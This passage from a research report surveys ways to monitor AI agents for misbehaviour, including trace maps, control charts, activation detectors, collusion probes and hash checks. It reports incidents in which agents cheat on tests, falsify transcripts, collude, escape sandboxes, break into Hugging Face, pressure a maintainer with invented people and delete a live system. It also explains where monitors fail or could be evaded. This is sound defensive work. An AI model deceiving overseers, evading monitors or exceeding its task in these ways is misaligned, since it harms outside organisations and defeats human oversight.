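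These counts cover only the group known to contain the misbehaviour. A reviewer who does not know which group to suspect has to read the start of every group's list. The first case found may also not show every kind of misbehaviour. On ImpossibleBench, Zhong and colleagues read 12 actions to identify the full range of tricks, which still took them less than ten minutes.

Hodoscope did better than a conventional outlier search on all three benchmarks, even though the researchers tuned the outlier search with the correct answers. On SWE-bench, the outlier search needed 87 actions, more than random order did. If a model cheats often, cheating is common within its own group, so Hodoscope looks for actions that are frequent in one group and rare in the others.

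Once a person has identified a trick, a language model can look for other instances of it, but adding examples to the model's instructions can help or hurt. Zhong and colleagues gave several reviewing models six examples from ImpossibleBench. The AUC of GPT-4o-mini, an older model, rose from 0.619 to 0.684. The AUC of the much stronger GPT-5.4-mini fell from 0.967 to 0.926, and the share of cheating it caught at a 5% false-positive rate fell from 86% to 58%. OpenClawBench's guide to anomaly categories had helped all three models tested with it, so the harm may come from giving a capable reviewer a few specific tricks to look for. A company should test such additions before using them.

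Hodoscope reads the agent's own trace and so misses anything the trace omits. *AgentSpy* (2026) describes a system that runs the agent in an isolated environment and records the system calls and network traffic of every process the agent starts. It summarises each run by the commands, files and network hosts involved. These summaries distinguished runs of different tasks in 92.2% of comparisons. They also revealed unrelated activity in 18% of the runs that passed every test, and reads of the grading files in 7% of them.

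### Limits that move with the agents

Comparing agents with their own past is harder because healthy agents change too. Control charts, which factories have long used to monitor production, raise an alarm when a reading lies too many standard deviations from the mean of a reference period. The behavioural fingerprint in the ABCD framework uses the same rule.

Suppose the company now runs five copies of the invoice agent, which together make several thousand payments a week. In the first five weeks, they refer 2.0%, 2.2%, 1.8%, 2.1% and 1.9% of payments to the clerk. The mean is 2.0% and the standard deviation is 0.158 percentage points, so limits set three standard deviations either side of the mean are 1.53% and 2.47%. The company then takes on a wholesaler that sends large invoices, and all five agents correctly refer more payments to the clerk. In week 11, planted text stops two of them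 from referring any.

| Week | Share referred | Fixed limits, 1.53% to 2.47% | Limits from the previous five weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2.2% | No alarm | 1.53% to 2.47%, no alarm |
| 7 | 2.3% | No alarm | 1.50% to 2.58%, no alarm |
| 8 | 2.4% | No alarm | 1.44% to 2.68%, no alarm |
| 9 | 2.6% | Alarm | 1.60% to 2.76%, no alarm |
| 10 | 2.7% | Alarm | 1.50% to 3.06%, no alarm |
| 11 | 1.7% | No alarm | 1.82% to 3.06%, alarm |

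The fixed limits raise two false alarms and then miss the attack, because 1.7% was normal before the wholesaler arrived. The adaptive limits follow the shared drift and catch the sudden fall.

In *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026) apply this idea to agents' answers to test questions. They must first turn the answers into positions, using a method that Bridgeford and Helm (2025) call the Temporal Data Kernel Perspective Space (TDKPS) in *Detecting Perspective Shifts in Multi-agent Systems*.

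The monitor puts the same *M* questions to every agent at regular intervals, several times each because the answers vary. It embeds the answers and averages them for each question. An agent at a given time is then a table *X* with one row of numbers per question, and the distance between two such tables is

*D* = ‖*X* − *X*′‖ / *M*

where the double bars mean the square root of the sum of squared differences. Suppose there are only two questions and each average answer is a single number. An agent that moves from (1, 4) in March to (1, 7) in April has travelled √(0² + 3²) / 2, or 1.5.

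TDKPS places every agent at every time in one low-dimensional space, so that the distances between positions match these values as closely as possible. Helm and colleagues then compare the whole set of positions at each time with the set at every other time. They use these differences to derive a single number for the state of the system at each time and plot it on the control chart.

The charts were tested on five simulated agents that ran on GPT-4o-mini and answered 50 questions. The correct answers to ten questions changed over time, and most agents could learn the new ones only by asking other agents. When agents kept their first answers, their accuracy on the changing questions fell to about 20%, which is no better than chance, so a healthy system had to drift from those answers. Limits fixed between steps 100 and 300 later produced repeated false alarms, while limits based on the latest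 200 steps produced few.

They then made one agent malfunction from step 400 by having it reply with a set phrase instead of an answer. When the rate of such replies rose to 75% within ten steps, the system's position jumped and crossed the limits several times in a row. In 100 further simulations, with a simple program in place of the language model, a rise spread over 100 steps still caused clear peaks in the alarm rate, even with limits at five standard deviations. An agent that changed slowly enough mostly stayed within the adaptive limits, because they moved with it.

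Even a sudden change raises alarms only for a limited time. Helm and colleagues prove that the alarm rate returns to normal once the reference window contains only readings from after the change. Their proof assumes independent readings, which they acknowledge is unrealistic, but the invoice example shows the same effect. In week 12, the reference period includes the attack, which widens the limits to 1.17% and 3.51%. Another reading of 1.7% would raise no alarm, so the company has to investigate the first one.

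Fixed limits do not absorb changes in this way, but they flag legitimate learning as a fault. Helm and colleagues conjecture that no monitor can accept all legitimate change and detect every adversary. They have proved the weakness only for adaptive charts, and suggest that combining different charts may make evasion harder.

*Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (2026) describes another approach, in which a monitor can learn what kind of change to look for without updating its definition of normal. The monitor uses past observations to bet on how the data may have shifted. The operator must still decide whether a detected change is legitimate.

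In the simulations, the researchers calculated every position from the complete run, including later steps, which a live monitor cannot do. Their chart shows that the system has changed but not which agent is responsible. It also depends on answers to test questions, so it could miss an invoice agent that answers correctly but pays the wrong account.

### Distance from normal activations

Some monitors examine a model's activations, the long lists of numbers it computes as it processes text. Activations can differ even when two answers look equally harmless. Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Go Rogue*, use them to find compromised agents in a group. Their method, AcMAS, takes the activations from the model's final layer at the last token of each response.

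AcMAS first records activations *h* from benign runs, scales each to length 1 and averages them to get a centre *μ*. It scores a new activation by its cosine distance from that centre:

*δ* = 1 − cos(*h*, *μ*)

The cosine depends only on the angle between the two lists of numbers, not their lengths. Suppose activations had only two numbers and the centre was (0.6, 0.8). An activation of (4, 3) points in the direction (0.8, 0.6), so its cosine with the centre is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8, or 0.96, and its distance is one minus that, or 0.04. For (12, 5), the distance is 0.14. With Xu and colleagues' usual threshold of 0.12, AcMAS would flag only the second activation.

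The tests of AcMAS used groups of agents that exchange messages while working on a task. In some groups, all agents worked in fixed rounds, and in others each agent acted when its own task was ready. Two of the five attack settings used misleading text written to resemble ordinary input, one on common-sense questions and the other on school mathematics. A third altered the results of tool calls, and the other two planted false information in agents' memories. The attacks compromised up to 40% of the agents in a group.

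With OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-20B, AcMAS reached an F1 of 0.92 to 0.95, with a false-positive rate of 4% to 7%. It worked almost equally well with and without fixed rounds. G-Safeguard, a detector that relies on a map of the agents' communications, reached an F1 of 0.69 to 0.74 with fixed rounds and 0.41 to 0.46 without them. Recording and scoring an activation took a few milliseconds.

A false-positive rate of 5% would still produce about one false alarm per round in a group of 20 honest agents. Xu and colleagues make an alarm less disruptive by correcting the suspect agent instead of removing it. They shift its activations towards the centre and generate the response again. This brought the group's accuracy close to that of a group not under attack.

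Calculating the centre requires only benign runs, but the threshold depends more on known attacks because it was chosen on validation data that included compromised agents. The best value varied only between 0.10 and 0.14 across the five settings, so one threshold may work for several attacks of this kind. Xu and colleagues did not test attackers who try to keep the agents' activations close to the centre.

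A change of task is a more immediate problem. When Xu and colleagues built the centre from 100 benign traces of common-sense questions and applied it to agents using tools, AcMAS flagged every benign case. Adding 150 benign traces of the new task reduced the false-positive rate to 70%, and adding 300 reduced it to 7%. Discarding the old centre and computing a new one is quicker, requiring only 50 to 100 traces of the new task.

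It is also uncertain what the activations indicate. In Xu and colleagues' example of memory poisoning, the compromised agent has different instructions from the others, including an order to convince them of its answer. The detector might respond partly to those instructions rather than to the harm. *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (2026) cites work by Kale and Vishwanath in which detectors of injected text did little more than detect that an injection was present. The position and length of a message alone were enough to pass the usual test. A stricter test of AcMAS would give honest agents equally unusual instructions and check whether those agents trigger alarms.

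AcMAS needs the model's internal activations, so it works only with models that a company runs itself or whose provider gives access to them. It would not work for the invoice agent if the agent's model ran on an outside service that returns only text. Xu and colleagues suggest using AcMAS on local models that handle sensitive tasks, even if other work goes to an outside provider.

### A fault that every agent shares

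All these methods measure a difference, so they work poorly when there is none. If all five copies of the invoice agent have the mistaken €50,000 limit from the earlier example, their actions occupy the same part of Hodoscope's map, and the difference in density is zero. Something close to this happened with Commit0, where five models lost points when the maintainers removed the history, but only one of them stood out on the map.

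A group of different models offers some protection, but less than it would if their errors were independent. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) cite Kim and colleagues' evaluation of more than 350 language models. When two models both answered a question wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. If each question had three equally tempting wrong answers and the models erred independently, they would agree a third of the time.

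Agents can also pick up faults from one another. Reid and colleagues describe a case from AI Village, a public experiment in which models from several companies share a chat and a file system. OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts. Another agent then created an empty file with a matching name, and other agents took it as proof that the list existed. Four agents spent four days looking for it, although people repeatedly told them there was no list. Comparing the four would have revealed little, because they were all making the same mistake.

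As with the mistaken limit, finding a shared fault requires a standard from outside the group. The company could give the agents a few invoices for which it already knows the correct action. Reid and colleagues similarly recommend regularly checking agents' facts and terms against an external source.

### A baseline that was never normal

Comparing agents with their past requires a period when they behaved properly, to define what is normal. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports experiments that had no such period, because the models' performance declined from the first turn as their conversation history grew.

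In one study, the best monitor, set to a false-alarm rate of 5%, detected only 6.7% of the planned changes. In another, most versions of one measure could not meet the false-alarm target, and the other measures detected at most 11% of changes within 33 turns. These monitors were little better than random alarms. More data of the same kind would not have helped, because the reference conversations contained the same decline.

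An attacker can contaminate a baseline. Helm and colleagues point out that a live version of their monitor would need a reference period to fix its coordinates, and that an attacker active during that period would influence the monitor's results for all later behaviour. The company would have to check the reference traces, preferably against outside records such as confirmed payments.

A clean baseline can also become invalid suddenly when a provider releases a new model version. *Recursive Governance* (2026) notes that the company using the model may record no change of its own, so the monitor keeps comparing the new model with the old one's behaviour. This can cause false alarms or false reassurance. The paper proposes suspending the agent, deleting the baseline and building a new one before the agent returns to work.

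*Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that after a monitor detects a lasting change, its old thresholds may no longer keep false alarms at the intended rate. A confirmed change in the invoice agents' workload would therefore be a reason to recalculate the thresholds as well as close the alarm. Recalculating them before anyone has confirmed the cause could make an attack part of the new baseline.

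### Agents that look normal one at a time

In the earlier example of the false purchase order, the harm is visible only when someone reads the two agents' records together. *When Local Monitors Miss Compositional Harm* (2026) states the general limit that a local monitor can catch only harm it can distinguish from harmless traffic using the data it sees. A better baseline for each agent does not help if the evidence is in how the agents' behaviour relates.

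The same problem arises when agents work for different users. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (2026) finds that monitors limited to one context at a time miss most attacks split among several accounts, and proposes pooling the accounts' records.

Pooling requires records that can be joined. Reid and colleagues observe that in a system with several agents, no single log contains the whole sequence of events. They recommend logging every handoff between agents and giving each running copy its own lasting identity. Some harm results from many actions that were each reasonable, so even a complete record of it contains no decisive step.

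When agents coordinate secretly, their messages may look innocent. In *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, Rose and colleagues (2026) therefore examine activations across a whole group of agents. They train probes, small classifiers that read a model's activations, on agents instructed to collude. A version of Claude Sonnet that read the transcripts caught only 11 of 20 colluding runs, even when given examples. The probes transferred only partly to collusion that arose without instructions, so success on staged cases may overstate how well they would work on real ones.

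*Multi-Agent Collusion and the J-Space* (2026) proposes J-PACT, a method that needs no labelled examples of collusion. It compares the agents within one run and looks for a pair whose activations share concepts that the other agents' activations lack. Across four open-weight models, its advantage over chance was 85% as large as that of the trained probes on the benchmark's main set of tasks.

J-PACT assumes that all agents use the same model and that the honest ones share a role. Otherwise, two honest agents might resemble each other because they do similar work. The method could therefore compare five copies of the invoice agent, but not an invoice agent with a purchasing agent. For those two, the company would still have to match orders, invoices and payments across their records.

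## Evidence from deployed monitoring and from incidents

Cloud providers now sell behavioural monitoring for agents, and AI companies use it on their own agents. Both have described publicly how their systems work, but not how much misbehaviour the systems catch or how often they raise false alarms. The most detailed evidence from practice therefore comes from incidents, chiefly two in July 2026 in which agents under test acted against real organisations. In both cases, the alarm that led people to stop the agents came from general security tools, days after the trouble began.

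### Monitors on offer and in use

Google Cloud's *Agent Anomaly Detection overview* describes a service for agents built with Google's development kit. The service reads the kit's logs and traces, including prompts and responses. It analyses these records separately from the agent's work, so it doesn't slow the agent down, but it can't stop an action that is already complete.

The analysis has three layers. Small, fast models look for outliers in all the traffic, a slower layer reasons about the sessions they flag and explains its verdict, and a final layer examines individual tool calls and their inputs. The service looks for misused tools, abused privileges, failures that spread between agents, agents that abandon their assigned role, and runaway use of computing power. Customers must apply for access and then switch the service on for each agent. Like other detectors that read the harness's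 records, it would miss any unlogged action.

In *AGENTSEC07-BP04 Behavioral anomaly detection and agent containment*, AWS advises customers who build their own monitoring to set a separate baseline for each agent, because an agent that answers customers behaves very differently from one that writes code. A company might count a support agent's outgoing emails or a coding agent's commands. For the invoice agent, it might count payments per hour and changes to supplier accounts.

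AWS warns that detection without a baseline produces too many false alarms or misses problems. It recommends baselines that adapt to normal variation, which reduces false alarms. But such a baseline can also adapt to a lasting harmful change, as Helm and colleagues proved for adaptive control charts. For sufficiently severe alarms, AWS advises saving the agent's memory, open sessions and pending work before withdrawing its credentials, so that investigators don't have to rely on the agent's own logs.

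OpenAI built one of its monitors after a model misbehaved during internal use. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes the model, which was designed to work alone for very long periods. In one test, OpenAI told it to post its results only to Slack. The model spent an hour finding a way out of its sandbox and published the results on GitHub. In another case, it evaded a security scanner by taking a series of steps that could each look acceptable on its own.

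OpenAI suspended access to the model and added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions so far. If the monitor flags a possible attempt to evade a restriction, it can pause the session and prompt the user to review it. The user can let the work continue if the alarm was false.

OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour than before, and OpenAI rated everything they missed as low severity. One of the misses was a command to stop every process the model had permission to stop on a machine. It did no damage only because it timed out, so the rating seems to reflect the outcome more than the attempt. There was also no guarantee that the model would try the same things again in the replays. OpenAI says it has tuned the system to interrupt people less often, but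 gives no rates.

Another monitor covers OpenAI's internal coding agents. According to AINews, GPT-5.4 reads the full record of each session, including the agent's reasoning, and assigns a severity level within 30 minutes of the session ending.

OpenAI published its account of the long-running model on 20 July 2026. On the same day, its staff found evidence that other OpenAI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Those agents were part of a research test, whereas OpenAI had until then focused its monitoring of reasoning on internal coding work.

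### The attack on Hugging Face

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit software weaknesses. OpenAI ran it in an environment that was supposed to have no direct internet access, and switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. In OpenAI's tests, no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, some of which may be impossible. Agents that could not find a proper solution looked for ways to cheat.

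*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (METR, 2026) reports an investigation by two employees of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research. It found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an internal store of software packages they could all reach. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the test was scored.

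OpenAI's technical report on the incident describes how the agents reached the internet, used login details that people had accidentally exposed there, and entered Hugging Face's internal systems between 11 and 13 July. It also lists the signals people received before and after the attack.

| Date in 2026 | Signal | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission | No immediate response described |
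| 27 June | A security tool detected scanning of the internal network | On-call staff traced it to ExploitGym and advised that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | An alert followed the failure of the package store under heavy agent activity | Staff found that agents had gained administrator control, rebuilt the store and resumed cyber tests on 7 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced a break-in | OpenAI asked the next day whether its own data was affected |
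| 19 July | A security tool detected unusual activity by the package store's accounts | Staff stopped the test and linked the agents to the break-in on 20 July |

The first confirmed leak from Hugging Face's systems happened early on 11 July. The alarm that led to the discovery came a little over eight days later, after Hugging Face had announced the break-in, and concerned a separate intrusion into OpenAI's own systems.

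The alarm in June came much sooner, within about a day of the agents gaining administrator control of the package store. Staff identified the agents' message board but let the test continue, a decision that better detection alone would not have corrected. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes a failure to act on several warning signs, and OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

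Each alarm flagged an anomaly in the broad sense, such as a network scan or odd account activity. OpenAI does not attribute any of them to a baseline of how a particular agent normally works. Comparing agents with each other would have helped only with the right comparison group. METR found that over 90% of the 533 agents that had used the message board for at least four hours before the attack took part in it. Participants would therefore have stood out only in comparison with the tens of thousands of other agents that OpenAI had launched in the same tests.

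OpenAI has since extended its monitoring of reasoning and actions to research tests. It says the current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible because many agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI makes this claim after studying the incident and does not report how many false alarms the monitor would have raised.

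OpenAI also now requires staff to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that an urgent alert is false. In June, the equivalent alert led to advice that the test could continue.

### Replaced files and falsified transcripts

OpenAI found that, during the same tests, agents had replaced a trusted program image in the package store's cache with one of their own. Any test that later requested the image by its trusted name could have received the replacement, although OpenAI found no evidence that any did. Judging from how digests work, comparing the stored image with a digest approved beforehand would probably have exposed the swap, but the investigation did not test this.

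The agents also tried to falsify their own transcripts, wrongly believing that the scorer would read them to see whether they had solved the task properly. METR found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the roughly 1,300 it examined, in which agents had made the record of a tool call differ from what happened. The cases it noticed were obvious, small-scale trials. It expects the true share to be somewhat higher, because its automated search missed several known cases.

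OpenAI, by contrast, states that none of the observed attempts to manipulate the record of tool calls affected the logs that ultimately reach its graders or monitors. Yet METR received its transcripts from OpenAI and regarded them as the kind of record a scorer would probably use. Both statements could be true if the graders and monitors use a different record. METR did not see OpenAI's report before publishing its own, so it could not address the discrepancy.

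A hash chain over the falsified transcripts would probably have passed verification, as one did for the false logs in Dai and colleagues' experiment. Several agents also looked for a way to edit existing entries, but METR saw no evidence that any had succeeded by 13 July, when its inquiry period ended. A hash chain would reveal such edits.

In these transcripts, an agent had to take preparatory steps before it could falsify later tool calls, and the transcript recorded those steps accurately. A behavioural detector that reacted to them could have warned the operator before the record became unreliable.

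A check on each agent's own state would probably have raised no alarm for most of the attack. The agents worked with the instructions and tools OpenAI had supplied, and they received messages from other agents through ordinary tool use. The definition of Contextual State Continuity includes such messages in a faithful history, even if they lead an agent to join a break-in. This conclusion is also an inference, since neither investigation tested a state-hash check.

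### Nineteen unauthorised actions in 122 runs

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a smaller incident later that month. Its *Incident Report*, published in August 2026, covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity test by seven models. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse. Agents took 19 unauthorised actions aimed at real people and organisations, spread across 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

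In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer, who refused the code. When someone challenged the proposal in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. AISI found no resulting harm.

The behaviour began on 25 July. On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring detected data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff stopped every run within an hour of the alarm. They then used software and expert reviewers to search all the transcripts, and found the full set of 19 actions.

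AISI had no real-time monitor on the agents and says one could have flagged or blocked the behaviour sooner. The discovery depended on one agent's choice of network, and the runs might have continued unnoticed for longer if that agent had used an ordinary connection.

AISI reports no tampering with the agents' stored state. No agent tried to escape its sandbox or attack AISI's systems, and the activity that the agent edited was on a public site. One agent also left instructions on GitHub, which a digest of the agents' state would not cover, and agents in later runs found and used them. A state-hash check would probably have passed in all ten runs, although AISI does not discuss such a check.

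The rate of 10 in 122 is weak evidence about ordinary use, because the tasks were difficult, the filters were off, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to treat going beyond the intended task as the only way to succeed. No good rate is available for ordinary use. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, left test environments or faked results. That count can't be used to work out how common such behaviour is without the number of sessions in which nothing went wrong.

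### What agents write about their plans

Many models write out their reasoning before they act. METR found that agents recognised that the attack on Hugging Face was outside their task and unethical, but joined it because they wanted to help the group. At least 20% of the agents in its dataset expressed a clear interest in falsifying their transcripts, while an earlier estimate with a looser definition was about 50%. OpenAI also found that its models were highly explicit about trying to deceive the automated graders.

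An agent's written reasoning is most useful when the action itself is ambiguous. If an invoice agent changes a supplier's account number, the tool call looks the same whether the agent is correcting an error or following a thief's instruction. Its reasoning may show which it believes it is doing, but an agent deceived by the thief may sincerely describe the change as a correction.

Models may write their reasoning less candidly if they expect it to be scrutinised. METR was struck that the agents wanted to alter the record of their actions but showed no interest in altering their reasoning, which a scorer with full access could also have read. One explanation it offers is that OpenAI tries not to train models on their written reasoning, so they may have learned not to worry about a scorer reading it.

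In September 2026, OpenAI reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor. A company that relies on monitoring an agent's reasoning would have to retest this method with each new model, and would still need a record of the agent's actions in case the reasoning became uninformative.

### Which signals experts trust

A few weeks before the July incidents, *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) examined how outsiders might detect AI systems operating beyond human control. It drew on interviews with 14 specialists in fields such as AI security, cybersecurity and digital investigation. The interviewees favoured anomaly detection for threats nobody has seen before, but said its record in cybersecurity was mixed.

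Bollinger and colleagues trusted an agent's outputs most among behavioural signs. They recommended looking for agents that do far more than a task requires or apply great sophistication to a trivial goal. They rated continuous activity at an inhuman pace much lower because it is easy to mimic. They considered network traffic to the few companies that run the most capable models to be the most reliable sign outside the agent's behaviour.

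In the July incidents, agents targeted outside organisations to pass a test, which fits the description of doing far more than a task requires. Yet the alarms came from network and account activity, largely because that was what people were monitoring. The interviews therefore give a reasonable list of signs to try, but they do not show how often each sign would work. Bollinger and colleagues acknowledge that nobody had validated their framework against a confirmed loss of control.

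Their report also describes a case from December 2025 in which an AWS coding agent, assigned a routine bug, chose to delete and rebuild the live system as the most efficient fix, which caused a 13-hour outage. Nothing in the account suggests that anyone had altered the agent's state, so a hash check would probably have matched there too. Deleting a live system to fix a small bug is the mismatch between task and action that the interviewees recommended watching for.

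Capable agents may resemble normal users, leaving little unusual behaviour to detect. Ordinary software can also resemble an agent. Canale and Soulis (2026) found this in *Detecting Shadow AI* when they looked for agents that employees run on office computers without approval. Such an agent typically stays connected to a remote service and runs commands, but so does a program installer or an administrator's script. Canale and Soulis argue that any agent can have a "behavioural twin", the same program connected to a service unrelated to AI.

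Canale and Soulis compared detectors on 12 artificial agents, 3 AI components and 9 harmless workloads, repeating the test five times on one Windows workstation. Two rules based only on behaviour flagged every behavioural twin (a harmless workload that behaves like an agent). Canale and Soulis' program, Agent Detector, also checks which remote service a process is using and looks for signs such as installed software and configuration files. It flagged none of the twins and found every agent in most of the runs.

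Evidence of identity also has limits. For some providers, Windows keeps the name that identifies the service for only one to five minutes. A single scan detected an intermittently active agent only about one time in three. Agent Detector runs every hour, so if each scan had an independent one-in-three chance, it would find such an agent on about 96% of eight-hour days. The scans could still miss an agent that ran briefly and never returned.

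Canale and Soulis consider their test too small to rank detectors, and it examined whether a program was an agent, not whether an agent was misbehaving. The invoice agent poses a similar difficulty, though, because a payment to a thief can follow the same steps as an honest one. A record of who confirmed the account can distinguish the two.

### A hundred bad sessions in a million

In the earlier example with 10 faulty runs in 10,000, the detector had a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%, and about one alarm in twelve was correct. Suppose a company instead runs 1,000,000 sessions, of which 100 are bad. The same detector finds 90 of the bad sessions but also flags 1% of the 999,900 harmless ones, or 9,999, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred is correct. With a false-positive rate of 0.01%, it would raise about 100 false alarms, and nearly half of all alarms would be correct.

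In general, if a share *q* of sessions is bad, a detector with recall *r* and false-positive rate *f* has a precision of

*P* = *qr* / (*qr* + (1 − *q*)*f*)

Precision reaches one half when true and false alarms are equal in number, which here requires a false-positive rate of about 0.009%. Several of the detectors tested on action traces had false-positive rates of roughly 3% to 7%, which would produce 30,000 to 70,000 false alarms in a million sessions.

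Confirming a false-alarm rate below 0.01% would take about 30,000 harmless sessions with no false alarms, compared with about 300 for a rate below 1%. Someone would also have to verify that those sessions were harmless.

Reviewing sessions in stages reduces the number of alarms people have to handle. A fast detector checks every session, and a slower reviewer, such as a large language model, checks only those the detector flags, as in Google Cloud's service. The following table shows how many alarms would reach people under different assumptions.

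| Arrangement | Bad sessions found | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| One detector with 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| One detector with 90% recall and a 0.01% false-positive rate | 90 | 100 | 47% |
| The 1% detector, then a reviewer that keeps 95% of bad sessions and 2% of harmless ones | 86 | 200 | 30% |
| The 1% detector, then a reviewer that keeps 95% of bad sessions and 20% of harmless ones | 86 | 2,000 | 4% |
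| A detector with 99% recall and a 5% false-positive rate, then the reviewer that keeps 95% and 2% | 94 | 1,000 | 9% |

At 15 minutes per alarm, a person would need more than 2,500 hours to check everything the 1% detector flags. Adding the reviewer that keeps only 2% of harmless sessions cuts this to about 71 hours.

That saving depends on how well the reviewer handles harmless sessions that already look suspicious. A reviewer that wrongly flags 2% of harmless sessions in general may wrongly flag 20% of the harmless sessions that an earlier detector flagged, especially if both respond to the same features. A company should therefore measure the reviewer's error rate on sessions the detector has flagged.

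The reviewer also never sees the bad sessions that the first detector misses. The last row of the table shows that making the first detector more sensitive recovers most of them. However, the reviewer then has to read about 50,000 sessions instead of 10,000. Thorough reading can be expensive. METR used about $400,000 of computing credit to analyse the Hugging Face messages and about 1,300 very long transcripts, and it still had to delegate much of the work to AI agents that it calls "often-unreliable".

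The calculation counts each session separately, but an operator does not need to catch every participant in a joint attack. If a detector had an independent 1% chance of flagging each of 700 participants, it would flag at least one 99.9% of the time. The real chance would be lower, because agents that run on the same model and share methods may evade the detector in the same way. An alarm about one agent is a good reason to search the records of the others, as AISI did.

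Misbehaviour is also far more common in some settings than in others. In AISI's test, a detector with 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate would on average flag nine of the ten bad runs and about one of the 112 harmless ones. About nine alarms in ten would be correct, so staff could stop a run at every alarm without stopping many harmless ones.

An operator can also focus monitoring where trouble is most likely. Tasks that no model had solved made up 22% of ExploitGym, but OpenAI found that they made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the agents' message board. Agents that had made no progress for a long time would therefore have been good candidates for closer review.

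The detector's precision would fall again in ordinary use. OpenAI reports from preliminary experiments that its commercial harness and instructions could reduce agents' tendency to attack outside their task to less than 1% of the level in a bare test environment. If the share of bad runs in AISI's test were 100 times smaller, the detector's precision would drop from 89% to about 7%. Staff who stopped every flagged run would then interrupt about 13 harmless runs for each bad one.

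## Prototypes that combine hash checks with behavioural monitoring

An attacker can target a behavioural detector as well as the agent it monitors. Anyone who can edit the detector's files could add a thief's account to the baseline or raise the alarm threshold from 8 bits to 80, and the detector would then accept almost anything the agent did. Hash checks can expose such edits, and the detector can assess actions that pass a hash check. Several groups have built prototypes that use both ideas, but none has compared hashing alone with hashing plus anomaly detection on the same attacks.

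### What each check gives the other

A company can put the detector's program, baseline and threshold under the same hash check as the agent's state, so that work starts only if all match approved versions. A hash chain can protect the log that the detector reads. In *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026), a design for economies of autonomous agents, behaviour monitors read a cryptographically secured log, so that an agent cannot hide a fault by editing its own records. *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (2026) keeps the log in an append-only store that the agents cannot reach. Neither measure helps if the harness writes false entries.

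A baseline that updates itself needs extra care because its digest changes with every update. The company could record each update in a ledger, as ElephantAgent does for agent state. If the baseline had gradually come to accept payments to a thief, an auditor could use the ledger to look for the update that first allowed them and restore the version before it.

A digest also identifies which version of an agent a behavioural test examined. If the invoice agent passes a test in March and someone edits its instructions in April, the digests no longer match, and the company knows it has to repeat the test.

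Behavioural monitoring examines changes that the hash check accepts, such as when the agent copies a thief's account number into the supplier memory. A detector that flags such a change also identifies the point to return to, and the ledger can confirm that a backup from just before the change is genuine. ElephantAgent's recovery worked this way, but used a language model instead of a behavioural detector.

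### From digest check to response

*Proof of Execution* (Rhodes and Kang, 2026) describes an order of operations that suits combining hash checks with behavioural monitoring. The language model proposes an action, a gateway checks it against a contract that lists what the agent may do, and a separate component carries it out. Only that component holds the credentials for making changes, and it must obtain a signed receipt from the log before each change. As long as nobody else obtains the credentials, every change within the system's scope has a log entry, which a hash chain cannot guarantee.

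Their design enforces rules and has no learned baseline. With a detector added, one payment by the invoice agent would go as follows:

1. The guard recomputes the digests of the agent's state and the detector's files. If any of them differs from the ledger, work stops.
2. The agent proposes to pay €1,240 to the account ending 4471, and the gateway checks the payment against fixed rules, such as the need for a purchase order.
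3. The log records the proposal and the gateway's decision.
4. The detector scores the proposal together with the earlier steps in the trace.
5. If the score is below the threshold, the payment component sends the money and the log records the bank's reply. Otherwise, the payment waits for a person.
6. The ledger records the digest of the agent's new state, and the next round of work can begin.

The detector can prevent a bad payment only if it gives its score before the money leaves. To limit delay and cost, *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* places fixed rules that take little compute before the language model auditor. The rules check each pending action and the preceding trace, and pass on only the actions that seem to need inspection. Another language model refines the rules on development data, weighing the harmful runs caught against false alarms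 and the cost of the audits.

In Rhodes and Kang's prototype, which ran on a single computer, the checks and records added about 2.7 milliseconds to each run. They also ran 10,000 trials of each kind of attack, editing logs and making changes that bypassed the gateway. The validator rejected every attacked trace and accepted every unaltered one. They note that this result follows from the checks' design, so it confirms that the mechanism works but does not show that it would withstand an attacker with a forged signature.

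A valid proof means only that the agent kept to its contract, so an agent whose contract contained the mistaken €50,000 limit would still receive one.

### Four combinations of results

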